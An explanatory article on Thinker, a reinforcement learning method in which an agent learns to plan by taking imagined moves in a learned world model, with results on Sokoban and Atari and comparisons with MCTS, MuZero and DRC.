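# Thinker: a reinforcement learning agent that learns to plan in the open

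## What Thinker is and the problem it addresses

Thinker is a reinforcement learning method, meaning that it trains an agent through trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Before each real move, the agent tries out a series of moves in a world model, a neural network that has learned to predict what an action will lead to. It then uses the predictions to choose its real move. Most earlier agents that looked ahead in a similar way followed a search procedure that programmers had written, but a Thinker agent has to learn which trial moves are worth making.

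Stephen Chung, Ivan Anokhin and David Krueger introduced the method in *Thinker* (2023), a paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. All three did the work at the University of Cambridge, though Anokhin had moved to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, by the time the paper came out. Krueger went into AI out of worry about what advanced systems might do to society, especially existential risk, according to a profile at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on such risks. The Thinker paper makes no argument about safety.

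### Sokoban as a learning problem

Chung and colleagues ran most of their tests on Sokoban, a Japanese computer puzzle from the early 1980s whose name means "warehouse keeper". The player moves around a small grid of walls and floor and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Unless that corner is a target, the level can no longer be solved, but the game continues. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a program that generates a new level for every game. Fewer than 0.7% of 40 million levels were repeats, so an agent gains little by memorising solutions. Their best agents needed about 50 steps to finish a level, so an early push can block one needed much later.

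Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, and rules for how actions change the state. In Sokoban, the state is the layout of walls, targets, boxes and player. The actions are mostly steps in the four directions. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and it is higher when, for example, a box lands on a target. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything that matters for the future, so it makes no difference how the boxes got where they are.

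A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state, usually in the form of a probability for every action. The value of a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect from it, discounted for delay. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on, then the value of state s is

v(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen under the agent's policy, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Chung and colleagues set γ to 0.97 in Sokoban, so delaying a reward by 50 steps reduces it to about 22% of its original size. Value distinguishes promising positions from hopeless ones. Once a box is stuck in the wrong corner, the value drops, though the rewards so far may look fine.

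Thinker's agents learn by actor-critic training, a standard method. A network produces both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the value of the current state (the critic). Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, write the update to the policy as

(g − v(s)) ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action a that the agent took in state s, and g is the discounted reward it went on to collect. The second factor is the direction in which to adjust the network so that the action becomes more likely. Suppose the critic predicted 4 and the agent collected 6. The difference is +2, and the network shifts towards that action. Had the agent collected 1, the network would have shifted away from it. The critic's estimate meanwhile moves closer to g. In practice the agent need not wait for the game to end: g can be the rewards over a limited number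 of steps plus the critic's own guess about the rest.

This recipe doesn't require a world model, and agents without one are called model-free. They can perform quite well on learned habits. In Sokoban, though, the standard model-free agent that Weber and colleagues trained solved fewer than 60% of levels even after a billion steps, and a larger network solved only 70%.

The other test in the Thinker paper is the Atari benchmark, a collection of 57 games for the Atari 2600 console, such as Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. The agent receives images of the screen and chooses joystick commands. Researchers usually convert the agent's scores to a scale on which random play earns 0% and a human tester earns 100%, then take the median or mean over all the games. The benchmark is especially hard for planners. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi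 by Planning with a Learned Model* that model-based methods had historically struggled on it.

### Planning before Thinker

Chung and colleagues use "planning" to mean consulting a world model to inform the next choice of action. By 2023 the best-known planning method was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom named in 2006. MCTS builds a tree of simulated futures, with the present state as its root and actions as its branches. Each pass starts at the root and moves down the tree, favouring branches that have looked good so far or have seldom been tried. When it reaches a new position, MCTS adds it to the tree, estimates its value, and uses that estimate to update the average value of every branch along the path. After a fixed number of passes, the agent typically plays the action with the most visits. People designed every part of this procedure, and it works very well.

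MCTS needs something to simulate with. For chess and Go, programmers can supply the rules. MuZero, the DeepMind system that Schrittwieser and colleagues built, instead learns a network that predicts the reward, the value and a sensible policy after each hypothetical action, and MCTS uses those predictions to search. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and it set a new record on Atari. It ran 800 simulations for each search in the board games and 50 in Atari. More search at play time helped considerably in Go but little in Atari, where the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. It is also hard for an observer to see what MuZero simulates, because its internal states have to yield good predictions of reward, value and policy but need not resemble a real board or screen.

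Other designs dropped MCTS but still looked ahead in a fixed pattern. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) describes TreeQN, a network that predicts the results of every possible sequence of actions up to a set depth and passes the estimated values back to the first move. The number of predictions grows quickly with depth. With five available actions, as in the version of Sokoban used by Chung and colleagues, looking five steps ahead takes 3,905 predictions. Farquhar and colleagues also tried to tie the predicted states to real ones, partly to make the plans readable. Performance did not improve, and they left open how to "generate reliably interpretable plans without compromising performance".

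The Imagination-Augmented Agents (I2A) of Weber and colleagues imagine one path for each available action, normally five steps long. Each path starts with that action, and a small network that imitates the agent's own policy chooses the rest. Another network reads the predicted images and rewards along the paths and learns to interpret them. I2A solved 85% of the Sokoban levels. It did about as well when Weber and colleagues swapped in a weak model, whose predictions lost or duplicated objects on the screen, while a simpler agent that just added up predicted rewards and values did far worse. So an agent can learn how far to trust a faulty model. But I2A cannot decide to imagine four paths for one action and none for another. *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) still describes how best to choose imagined actions as an open question.

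Guez and colleagues instead did without a world model. Their Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next, and it runs through its layers several times before each move. With ordinary actor-critic training, it solved 99% of the test levels in the easiest of three sets after a billion steps. It solved considerably more of the medium-difficulty levels when it had extra time before its first move, as one would expect of a planner. Guez and colleagues defined planning by such behaviour, so they considered this sufficient evidence, but it does not establish what the network does internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines whether DRC plans or has only learned elaborate rules of thumb.

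DRC is an implicit planner, which means any planning it does is hidden in the network's activations. An explicit planner queries a world model, and its queries leave a record, which helps anyone who wants to read the plan. The DRC network that *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses makes three passes before each move, and each pass involves 576 grids of numbers (three layers, each with six blocks of 32 channels).

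The method most similar to Thinker is the Imagination-based Planner (IBP), which Pascanu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (2017). They observed that an agent can use a model to evaluate a plan, but that the model doesn't show how to construct one, so they aimed to have the agent learn to construct plans too. IBP's manager decides at each step whether to act or to imagine. A controller proposes the action, the model predicts its outcome, and a memory collects the results. In the most flexible version they tried on a learned model, the manager could either continue from the latest imagined state or start again from the real one, which is much the same choice that Thinker agents have.

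Pascanu and colleagues tested IBP on a small spaceship that had to reach its mothership past the gravity of five planets, firing its thrusters at most three times. The agent flew better when it imagined more, and agents that could branch did better than agents limited to a single chain. When the researchers penalized imagining, the agent did less of it, and with a high enough penalty it stopped imagining altogether. That is good evidence that an agent can learn when to plan as well as how. But the only other test, which Pascanu and colleagues called preliminary, used mazes no larger than seven squares by seven and gave IBP a perfect model instead of a learned one.

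### The gap, and the idea from neuroscience

Chung and colleagues attribute the shortage of agents that learn to plan to the number of skills the agent must master at once. It must search for new candidate plans, evaluate each one, summarise the results so that it can compare plans, and execute the best. MCTS has a built-in part for each job: a rule for choosing branches, a value estimate, running averages and visit counts, and a final choice of action. A learner starts with none of these, and each skill is of little use without the others. If an agent finds a good sequence of pushes in its imagination and then forgets it, it gains nothing, and it can't tell from the reward that the search was sound and the memory failed. The model may also be wrong while it is still learning, so an imagined solution may depend on a box that the model has misplaced.

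Chung and colleagues give two reasons to learn a planning procedure even though MCTS works. The first is that a learned procedure can adapt to the state, the environment and the quality of the model, and can ignore the model where planning does not help. IBP's response to the penalty for imagining is at least a small example of this adaptation. The second is that, in machine learning, learned methods have often overtaken handcrafted ones once data and computing power were plentiful, though this history does not show that the same will happen with planning.

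Chung and colleagues drew on a hypothesis from neuroscience, long defended by György Buzsáki, that the brain thinks ahead by means of internalised actions. On this view, the brain uses similar machinery to act and to plan, but directs the action either to the world or to an inner model built from experience. Buzsáki (2018), in *Margaret Bidwell Memorial Lecture, Emergence of cognition from action*, describes loops of prediction between the brain's outputs and inputs that become internal through long training and can then run without outside cues. Buzsáki and Tingley (2023), in *Cognition from the Body-Brain Partnership*, suggest that thinking may be "time-deferred action in the body-disengaged brain". They offer this as an evolutionary hypothesis, and Thinker does not depend on its being true. Chung and colleagues took an engineering idea from it: if imagining is a kind of acting, one ordinary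 reinforcement learning algorithm can learn both. They therefore add the imagined moves to the task as extra steps, which turns the original MDP into what they call an augmented MDP.

On the strength of this they claim priority. Thinker, they write, is the first work to show that a reinforcement learning agent "can learn to plan with a learned world model in complex environments". The claim has three conditions, and by their account every predecessor fails at least one:

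- **Learned planning.** The agent must learn how to choose its imaginary actions. This rules out MuZero, TreeQN and I2A.
- **A learned model.** This rules out DRC, which has no world model at all.
- **A complex environment.** This rules out IBP, with its spaceship and its mazes.

So the claim is narrower than "the first agent that learns to plan", a description that fits IBP better. It also depends on some judgement calls. For instance, I2A's imagined paths come from a learned network, but that network is trained to copy the agent's real behaviour, not to imagine what would be most useful to know. Pascanu and colleagues called the spaceship task challenging, and its physics is far from trivial, but the task is much simpler than Sokoban or 57 Atari games. Chung and colleagues also name technical differences. IBP learns its imaginary actions by passing gradients through the model, which suits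 continuous quantities such as thrust better than a choice between left and right. It also does not predict future values and policies, which Chung and colleagues consider crucial in complex environments.

Chung and colleagues also claim that Thinker makes an agent's plans easy to interpret, because people can display the imagined steps as images before the agent takes any of them.

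## Building the agent, step by step

In principle, any reinforcement learning algorithm can train an agent on the augmented MDP, because the augmented task still consists of states, actions and rewards. Chung and colleagues used IMPALA, a fast variant of actor-critic training.

The agent needs a world model, a base policy (one that acts without planning), and an estimate of that policy's value. Thinker learns all three from scratch, but the search is easier to follow if we first take them as given.

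### One stage: imagined moves, then a real one

The agent takes K−1 imaginary steps before each real step, and these K steps together make up a stage. K is usually 20, so the agent imagines 19 moves for every move it makes.

In each imaginary step, the agent chooses a move and whether to reset. The move, or imaginary action, advances the world model by one step. If the agent resets, the model then returns to the current real state, where the next imagined path begins. In the real step, the agent also outputs both choices, but the move goes to the environment and the reset choice has no effect.

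The imagined states form a tree, with the current real state at its root and a branch for each action. A path can extend at most L moves from the root, where L is usually five. At that depth Thinker resets the model regardless of the agent's choice, because a learned model may be unreliable further ahead. When Chung and colleagues raised L to 10, the agent learned more slowly at first, presumably because the model had to learn longer sequences, but it eventually played Sokoban about as well.

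They illustrate a stage with a small example, in which there are two actions, a and b, K is 6 and L is 2:

| Step | Agent's choice | State reached | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, reset | b | model returns to the root |
| 2 | a, no reset | a | path continues |
| 3 | b, no reset | ab | forced reset at depth 2 |
| 4 | a, no reset | a, again | path continues |
| 5 | a, reset | aa | model returns to the root |
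| 6 | a or b | new real state | next stage begins |

The agent has now seen four imagined states: b, a, ab and aa. It spent step 4 revisiting state a because that was the only way to reach aa.

With these controls, the agent can reproduce many hand-designed searches. To search breadth-first, for example, it would try move a and reset, try move b and reset, and then work through the two-move sequences one by one. It could also imitate MCTS, but it could not search backwards from a solved puzzle because the model only runs forwards.

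To test whether learning the imaginary actions matters, Chung and colleagues replaced them all with random ones and trained only the real actions. Performance in Sokoban dropped significantly, so giving the agent a random sample of possible futures isn't enough.

The length of the stage, by contrast, is fixed. The agent can't stop early when the right move is obvious or search longer when it isn't. *Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) removed this restriction by adding an action that ends the search, and gave the agent a small penalty for every step. In a puzzle about packing a knapsack from nine items, with a penalty of 0.002 per step, the modified agent scored 0.933 after penalties and used an average of 3 search steps per move. The best agent with a fixed stage length scored 0.900 and used 9. But in two versions of the puzzle that gave a bonus for a perfect solution, the modified agent did worse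 than the fixed one at the highest penalty Wang tried.

### Scoring the imagined paths

To compare paths, Thinker computes a rollout return for each. For a path through states 0, 1, …, n, this is

g = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + … + γⁿr̂ₙ + γⁿ⁺¹v̂ₙ

where r̂ₖ is the reward that the model predicts on reaching state k, v̂ₙ is the estimated value of the last state, and γ is the discount factor. The value term stands in for everything that would happen after the path stops, so the agent doesn't have to imagine the game to its end.

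Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.9 and that the model predicts a reward of 1 on reaching ab and 0 everywhere else. Let the estimated values be 0.5 for b, 0.4 for a, 1.0 for ab and 0.1 for aa. Action b leads to only one imagined state, so it has a single return:

- b: 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

Action a leads to three, counting the state a itself:

- a: 0 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- a, then b: 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 1.71
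- a, then a: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081

Thinker condenses these results into three hints for each action. The mean return is 0.45 for b and (0.36 + 1.71 + 0.081) / 3 = 0.717 for a. The maximum return is 0.45 for b and 1.71 for a. The visit count is 1 for b and 2 for a, because the agent entered a twice.

The mean return is the average that MCTS keeps for each branch. Here it understates the value of a, since the agent would be unlikely to follow a with another a. The maximum is unaffected by that bad continuation, but a single false prediction of a reward at ab would inflate it. The visit count shows how much of the search went to each action. The agent has no fixed rule for combining the three, so it might pick b in the real step, though a trained agent would have little reason to.

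### What the agent receives

The most direct way to inform the agent would be to hand it every imagined state. In Sokoban, 19 colour images of 80 by 80 pixels come to 364,800 numbers, and the agent would have to learn to extract a plan from them. Chung and colleagues instead summarise the search in a short vector, the tree representation. It has 10|A| + K + 9 numbers, where |A| is the number of possible actions. With Sokoban's five actions and K = 20, that makes 79:

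| Content | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Root state: reward, value, base policy, the action that led there, hints | 27 |
| Latest imagined state: the same items | 27 |
| Current path: return, rewards so far, discount reached | 3 |
| Highest return found from the root | 1 |
| Position within the stage | 20 |
| Whether the model has just reset | 1 |

The entries for the root help the agent choose its real action, and those for the latest imagined state help it choose its next imaginary action. The agent also receives the model's internal activations for that imagined state, which contain details of the board's layout that would not fit in 79 numbers.

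The hints are handcrafted, so it is unclear how much of the planning the agent has learned. To test this, Chung and colleagues removed the hints and the other numbers that an agent could work out from earlier steps. The agent learned more slowly and finished slightly worse, but it still learned to plan. The standard agent has a recurrent network whose memory covers 40 steps, or two stages, so it can keep its own tally of the paths it has tried.

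They then restored the hints and removed the memory, and performance barely changed. When they removed both, the agent failed to learn to plan because it had no record of what it had imagined a few steps before. The agent therefore needs some record of its search, but it can learn to keep one itself, and the hints mostly shorten training.

The tree representation also caused a failure. Chung and colleagues trained one agent with K = 1, which leaves no imaginary steps. It did worse than an ordinary actor-critic agent on the original task, though one would expect the two to perform equally well.

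Chung and colleagues first suspected the model's activations, which the agent received in place of the real image and which might have been better suited to prediction than to choosing moves. But supplying the real image instead didn't help. That left the tree representation, which contains an estimate of the current state's value even without any search. They speculated that this estimate was so useful to the critic that it relied on it and made little use of the board, so the actor never learned a good representation of the board either. When they tested this by masking the tree representation at random 20% of the time, performance recovered to the level of the ordinary agent.

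The remedy fits their diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because randomly hiding inputs can help a network in other ways. The problem also appeared only in an agent that couldn't plan. With K = 2, which allows a single imagined move per stage, the agent already did better than the ordinary one.

### Rewards and discounting

The agent receives the original task's reward for each real step and no reward for imaginary steps. If imagined rewards counted, the agent could increase its total reward by finding states where the model wrongly predicts a reward, even if its plans failed in the real environment. Because they don't count, an imaginary action helps the agent only if it leads to better real actions.

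The extra steps require a correction to the discount. If Chung and colleagues had kept Sokoban's rate of 0.97 for every step, a reward one real move away would have shrunk to 54% of its size over 20 steps. They therefore raise the rate to the power 1/K, which gives about 0.9985 per step and 0.97 over 20 steps, as in the original task.

Because 19 of every 20 steps give no reward, Chung and colleagues worried that rewards might be too rare to teach the agent to search. They added a planning reward, a bonus for any imaginary step that raises the highest return found so far in the stage. Step 3 in the example earns this bonus because it uncovers the path with a return of 1.71. They kept the bonus from distorting the agent's real moves, since otherwise the agent could stand still in the real game and repeatedly collect the bonus for imagining the same good plan. They also reduced the bonus to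 zero over the course of training.

The agent learned about as well without the planning reward and searched in a similar way, so the precaution was unnecessary. Chung and colleagues suggest that the critic does the same job. If the critic bases its estimate on the best return found so far, an imaginary step that reveals a better path raises the estimate immediately, so the agent can learn that the step was good without waiting for a real reward.

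*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) reports a related result for a much larger model, which draws its own pictures of future Sokoban boards. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded only success at the task, and the model learned to imagine a second plan only when it predicted that the first would fail. However, the model had already been trained on worked examples of imagined plans, which Thinker agents don't get.

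### The dual network

Thinker's world model has to predict the states and rewards the agent needs to simulate a sequence of actions, as well as the values and policies it needs to evaluate that sequence. Chung and colleagues split these predictions between two recurrent networks, together called the dual network. The state-reward network takes the current real state and a sequence of actions, and predicts the images, the rewards and the probability that the game ends. The value-policy network takes the same inputs plus the predicted images, and predicts the value and the base policy at each step.

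The split makes values easier to learn. If a predicted image shows a Sokoban level close to completion, its value should be high, and the value-policy network can infer this from the image. A single network could in theory discover the same intermediate step, but Chung and colleagues expect it would need far more data. If the predicted images are poor, the value-policy network can learn to ignore them and rely on the real state and the actions.

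Both networks learn from a store of the agent's 200,000 most recent real transitions. For each sequence of L steps, the state-reward network tries to minimise the sum of

(r̂ − r)² + termination error + 10 ‖f(ŝ) − f(s)‖²

where r and s are the actual reward and state, and hats mark the predictions. The value-policy network tries to minimise the sum of

0.25 (v̂ − v*)² + 0.5 × policy error

The policy error measures how far the base policy's probabilities are from the agent's actual choices. The target value v* is the sum of the real rewards over the next several steps plus the mean rollout return the agent found when it planned at the end of those steps. Chung and colleagues found training more stable with this mean than with a single predicted value, probably because it averages over several imagined paths.

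The last term of the state-reward network's loss is the feature loss. It is used instead of a pixel loss, ‖ŝ − s‖², which compares the predicted and actual images pixel by pixel and treats every pixel as equally important. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Nothing on the screen matters more to the player than the ball, but it covers only a few of the 6,400 pixels in a frame. A model trained with the pixel loss produced high-quality frames with no ball in them, because predicting something so small and fast would have reduced the loss very little.

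The feature loss compares the two images after passing both through f, the part of the value-policy network that encodes an image for predicting values and policies. A missing ball changes those predictions a lot, so it now counts as a large error. With this loss, models usually learned to draw the ball early in training. However, the loss barely penalizes the model for leaving out details that f doesn't encode, which is a drawback for people who want to read the agent's plans.

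Chung and colleagues train the two networks separately, for two reasons:

- **The encoder must not collapse.** If training on the feature loss could also adjust f, the easiest solution would be an encoder that maps every image to the same output. The loss would then be zero and the predictions worthless.
- **The images must remain predictions.** If the value-policy network's errors could reshape the predicted images, the images might drift towards whatever helps it to estimate values and stop resembling the future.

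In Sokoban, agents did much worse with a single network, and also with a dual network that had no loss on its predicted states. A single network that predicts no states is essentially MuZero's model. Using feature loss rather than pixel loss made little difference in Sokoban, perhaps because nearly everything in the image matters.

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) replaced MuZero's own model with the dual network. MuZero then played Sokoban better, so the dual network's benefit doesn't depend on a learned search. They also added the pixel loss to the feature loss so that the model would draw details that don't affect the reward, and this didn't hurt the agents' play.

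### How the base policy improves

The policy error in the second loss measures the difference between the base policy and what the agent did after planning. The base policy thus learns to imitate the planning agent without planning itself. The agent uses the base policy to search for better moves, the base policy learns to make those moves, and the next search starts from a better base policy.

Researchers call such a loop generalised policy iteration. MuZero has one too, with MCTS as the step that improves the policy. In Thinker, the agent learns this step.

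Thinker normally trains the base policy on the probabilities the agent assigned to each move, not just on the move it picked. Strictly speaking, this breaks the rules of an MDP, in which an environment receives only actions. When Chung and colleagues trained the base policy on the moves alone, learning started a little more slowly, but overall performance was much the same.

When the researchers removed the base policy and its value altogether, the agent failed to learn, even though it still had its memory and the model's activations. They offer two explanations. Without value estimates, the agent can judge a path only by following it to the end of the game, far beyond five moves. It also has no record of its past improvements to build on without a base policy. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it removed the policy and value together. Removing the values also emptied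 most of the tree representation, since Thinker uses them to compute the mean and maximum returns.

In another experiment, Chung and colleagues froze the base policy and trained the agent to search with a perfect model and no limit on depth. The frozen policy was barely better than random, with an average return of 0.12 in Sokoban, where the maximum is about 14. The agent still learned to search efficiently. With K = 10, it did about as well as a search of every three-move sequence, which takes 155 simulations. With K = 40, it beat an exhaustive five-move search.

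But the frozen-policy agent never solved more than 30% of the levels, while the full Thinker agent, with an imperfect learned model, solves about 95%. Some of that gap may be because the frozen-policy agent saw only the tree representation, not the board. Still, the size of the gap suggests that a good search can't make up for a poor base policy, and that much of Thinker's strength comes from repeating the loop.

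## How well it plays Sokoban and Atari

Chung and colleagues trained their Sokoban agents on 900,000 levels taken from the earlier work on DRC, the recurrent agent without a world model. Each training run lasted 50 million frames. A frame is one real move, so the 19 imagined moves before it don't count towards the total. They did five runs with different random seeds and averaged the results. These are the percentages of levels solved, next to the main competitors of 2023:

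| Agent | At 20 million frames | At 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 88% | 95% |
| DRC, as published | 80% | 93% |
| DRC, as rerun | 68% | 92% |
| Dreamer-v3 | 12% | 32% |
| MuZero | 0% | 21% |

Dreamer-v3 also learns a world model, but uses it to generate training data for its policy and doesn't search before each move. Chung and colleagues ran Dreamer-v3 and the second version of DRC themselves, three times each, and took the results for the other methods from earlier papers.

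Thinker clearly helps the actor-critic learner a lot. The learner solved 94.5% of levels with Thinker and 56.7% on the original task without it. This is the most informative comparison because both versions used the same learning algorithm and similar networks. Chung and colleagues also gave the plain learner its own settings, halving its learning rate when training proved unstable.

Thinker's lead over DRC is much smaller, at two or three percentage points by the end of training. Each percentage comes from the last 200 games of a handful of runs, so chance alone could shift it by about a point. Thinker's main advantage over DRC is that it learns faster, but it is hard to say how much faster because the two versions of DRC were 12 points apart at 20 million frames.

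The runs were also short, at 50 million frames. Researchers usually train the competing agents for at least 500 million. I2A had solved only 43% of levels at 50 million frames, about half its eventual rate, and DRC also kept improving well past that point. Chung and colleagues didn't train Thinker for 500 million frames, so its lead may not hold in longer runs.

### Whether the planning does the work

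Thinker agents differ from the plain learner in more than planning. For example, they also get value estimates and the activations of a trained model. To isolate the effect of planning, Chung and colleagues took agents trained with K = 20 and varied K while the agents played levels they hadn't seen. More planning raised the solving rate significantly, even at the end of training, when the base policy was already good. But the test is imperfect, because an agent used to 19 imagined moves may play badly with fewer just because the situation is unfamiliar.

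Chung and colleagues avoided that problem in a second experiment by training separate agents with K set to 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, so each was used to its own stage length. K = 10 was enough for the best performance, so nine imagined moves per real move suffice in Sokoban. The choice of imagined moves also matters, as the experiment with random imaginary actions showed.

Chung and colleagues then compared the agent's search with MCTS. They ran MCTS with a fully trained Thinker agent's world model, values and base policy, using between 5 and 2,560 simulations per move. MCTS needed 1,280 simulations to match the agent, which used a stage of 20 steps.

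An MCTS simulation ends when it adds a new position to the tree, however many old positions it passes through first, while a Thinker agent uses a step for every imagined move, whether or not the position is new. If the agent imagines move a, resets, and later goes through a again to reach a new position, it has used three steps, where MCTS would have used two simulations. This difference favours MCTS. The agent can see at most 19 new positions in 19 imagined moves, while MCTS can add 1,280 in 1,280 simulations.

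Thinker's search doesn't necessarily take 64 times less computation, because each imagined step also runs the agent's own network, which MCTS doesn't have. MCTS also used a model and a base policy trained alongside a different search, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Chung and colleagues suspect the opposite. They think the model would have been worse if MCTS had also generated the training data, because MCTS needs so many simulations to play Sokoban well.

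They also compared the searches themselves. From 20,000 positions, they measured how far the value of the best imagined path exceeded the estimated value of the starting position. The trained agent, the MCTS rule for choosing branches and random search usually gave similar results. But the agent was slightly more likely to find an exceptionally good path, mostly one that solved or nearly solved a level where the base policy would probably have failed. Such cases are rare because the policy already solves about 95% of levels, so a better search would mainly help with the rest.

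### Better search or better model

MuZero scored 21% partly because it used a weaker world model, so the score is less strong as evidence for learned planning than it looks. Chung and colleagues closed part of the gap in the 2024 study by giving MuZero the dual network.

Thinker still solved the most levels, with a much smaller search. MuZero had 100 simulations per move, and this time Chung and colleagues counted every step through the tree, as they do for Thinker, so MuZero could take about five times as many imagined steps. The result supports the case for learned search but doesn't settle it, because the two agents also learn their policies in different ways. The comparison covers only three runs per agent, each half as long as in 2023.

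### Atari

For Atari, Chung and colleagues trained an agent on each of the 57 games for 200 million frames. They kept the settings they had tuned on Sokoban, apart from a deeper network for the model and a higher discount factor of 0.99. On the usual scale, where 100% is human performance, the final scores were:

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 261% | 1372% |
| Thinker's base policy | 160% | 807% |
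| Same learner on the plain task | 102% | 514% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 868% |
| LASER | 431% | not available |

Rainbow has no world model and combines several improvements to an older method of learning the value of each action. LASER is an actor-critic agent that reuses stored experience. The median is a better guide than the mean here because a few very high scores pull up the mean.

The base policy doesn't plan, yet its median score is 58 points higher than the plain learner's. It imitates the planning agent, so it keeps some of the benefit of planning without any search. Searching before each move adds another 101 points.

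Thinker was well behind the best Atari agents even in 2023, as LASER's score shows. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they wanted to show an advantage over the plain task, not to master Atari. By that measure they succeeded in most games: Thinker scored higher than the plain learner in 42, lower in 14, and tied at zero in one. The individual scores vary wildly:

| Game | Plain task | Base policy | Thinker |
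|---|---|---|---|
| Chopper Command | 1,046 | 43,691 | 843,973 |
| Seaquest | 1,501 | 32,993 | 432,855 |
| Bank Heist | 379 | 1,531 | 1,529 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Alien | 13,869 | 229 | 230 |
| Asterix | 279,440 | 238,993 | 85,254 |

Thinker did best in shooting games such as Chopper Command and Seaquest. Chung and colleagues think that the agent benefits from predicting where fast objects will go, which may be hard to learn without a model. The gap between the base policy and the full agent, which can search, supports this explanation. In Seaquest, for example, search raises the score thirteenfold.

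In Bank Heist, by contrast, searching does not help. Each action in these experiments lasts four frames, so a five-move plan covers about a third of a second, and the player moves too slowly to change much in that time.

Montezuma's Revenge is hard for a different reason, which is that the player has to explore for a long time before earning any points. Nothing in Thinker encourages the agent to explore the real game, and imagining a few moves ahead doesn't help if the model's training data contains no rewards. Chung and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, a common way to encourage exploration.

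Thinker did badly on Alien and Asterix in different ways. In Alien, the agent scored about 230 with or without planning, so it seems to have learned almost nothing, while the plain learner did well. In Asterix, the base policy was reasonably good, but planning cut its score by almost two-thirds. Chung and colleagues don't explain either result individually, but they discuss why Thinker loses to the plain learner in some games. Thinker agents receive the model's activations instead of the real screen, and they suggest that the screen may be easier to learn from. They also blame the untuned settings, since training became less stable with the deeper network and the old learning rate.

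Scores on single games are not very reliable. Chung and colleagues ran three seeds on only five of the 57 games, and on one of those, Battle Zone, the scores were 78,740, 31,110 and 34,460. A score from a single run could easily be off by a factor of two. The median over all the games is more reliable, and the gap between medians of 261% and 102% is large.

Thinker's scores were still rising steeply when training stopped. An agent that has to learn to use a model as well as play the game may need more practice. Chung and colleagues point out that MuZero trained on 20 billion frames for its Atari results, a hundred times as many as Thinker. They didn't test whether Thinker would catch up with the best agents given that much training.

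### The computing cost

Frames are a generous measure for Thinker, because they leave out the imagined moves and the training of the model. On a machine with two A100s, a type of Nvidia chip for AI, a full Sokoban run took about:

| Agent | Days |
|---|---|
| Plain task | 1 |
| DRC | 2 |
| Thinker with a simpler network | 3 |
| Thinker | 7 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 8 |
| MuZero, 100 simulations | 10 |

Thinker is therefore competitive with other agents that use a world model, but it takes much more computing time than DRC. In the week that Thinker needs to play 50 million frames, DRC could play about 175 million. DRC was only two or three points behind at 50 million frames, so it might well score higher than Thinker if both had the same computing time.

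The simpler network, which has no memory, plays about as well and narrows the difference in training time with DRC to one day, making Thinker much more practical. In the 2024 study, Chung and colleagues report about 3 days for Thinker and 7 for MuZero, but those runs were half as long and used one A100 each, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### Design limits and later work

Chung and colleagues name several limits of the design besides the computation it needs. The agent must plan for a fixed number of steps, the model is deterministic, and the agent can plan only in single moves. Later researchers have made the most progress on the fixed number of steps.

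Dynamic Thinker, which can end its search early, learned to search at different times in different knapsack puzzles. In one standard version, Wang found that it didn't search before the first item and searched more as the knapsack filled up. In a version with a large bonus for a perfect solution, it often used the maximum of 20 steps before the first item, where one mistake could lose the bonus, and fewer later. Chung and colleagues had hoped that learned planning would adapt in this way.

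Letting the agent choose when to stop searching can also lower its score. In the puzzle with the large bonus, when searching carried no penalty, Dynamic Thinker scored 2.672, while the best agent with a fixed search length scored 2.767. Dynamic Thinker could have searched for just as long, so it presumably had trouble learning when to stop. Nobody has shown that Dynamic Thinker works in Sokoban or Atari.

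Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, describe Thinker as learning how to think, but not when. They study the second question with a "thought MDP", in which the agent has a thought state τ as well as the state s of its environment. At each step it either acts or changes its thought state, which earns no reward and leaves the environment as it was. When the agent updates its policy, it will choose a thought that leads to τ′ only if

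γ v(s, τ′) > the value of the best real action

So the agent thinks again only if the thought would improve its prospects by more than the delay would reduce them. Otherwise it acts. Hanna and Corrado also prove that, under their assumptions, an agent with an optimal policy never thinks, because thinking would delay the reward without improving its actions. On this account, thinking is useful while the policy is imperfect, and a fixed quota of 19 imagined moves becomes more wasteful as the base policy improves.

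Thinker and thought MDPs both assume that the environment pauses while the agent plans. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its version of Pac-Man the ghosts keep moving while the agent searches, and in Tetris the pieces keep falling. A small network chooses how long to search, from one to four frames, and a fast policy plays during the search.

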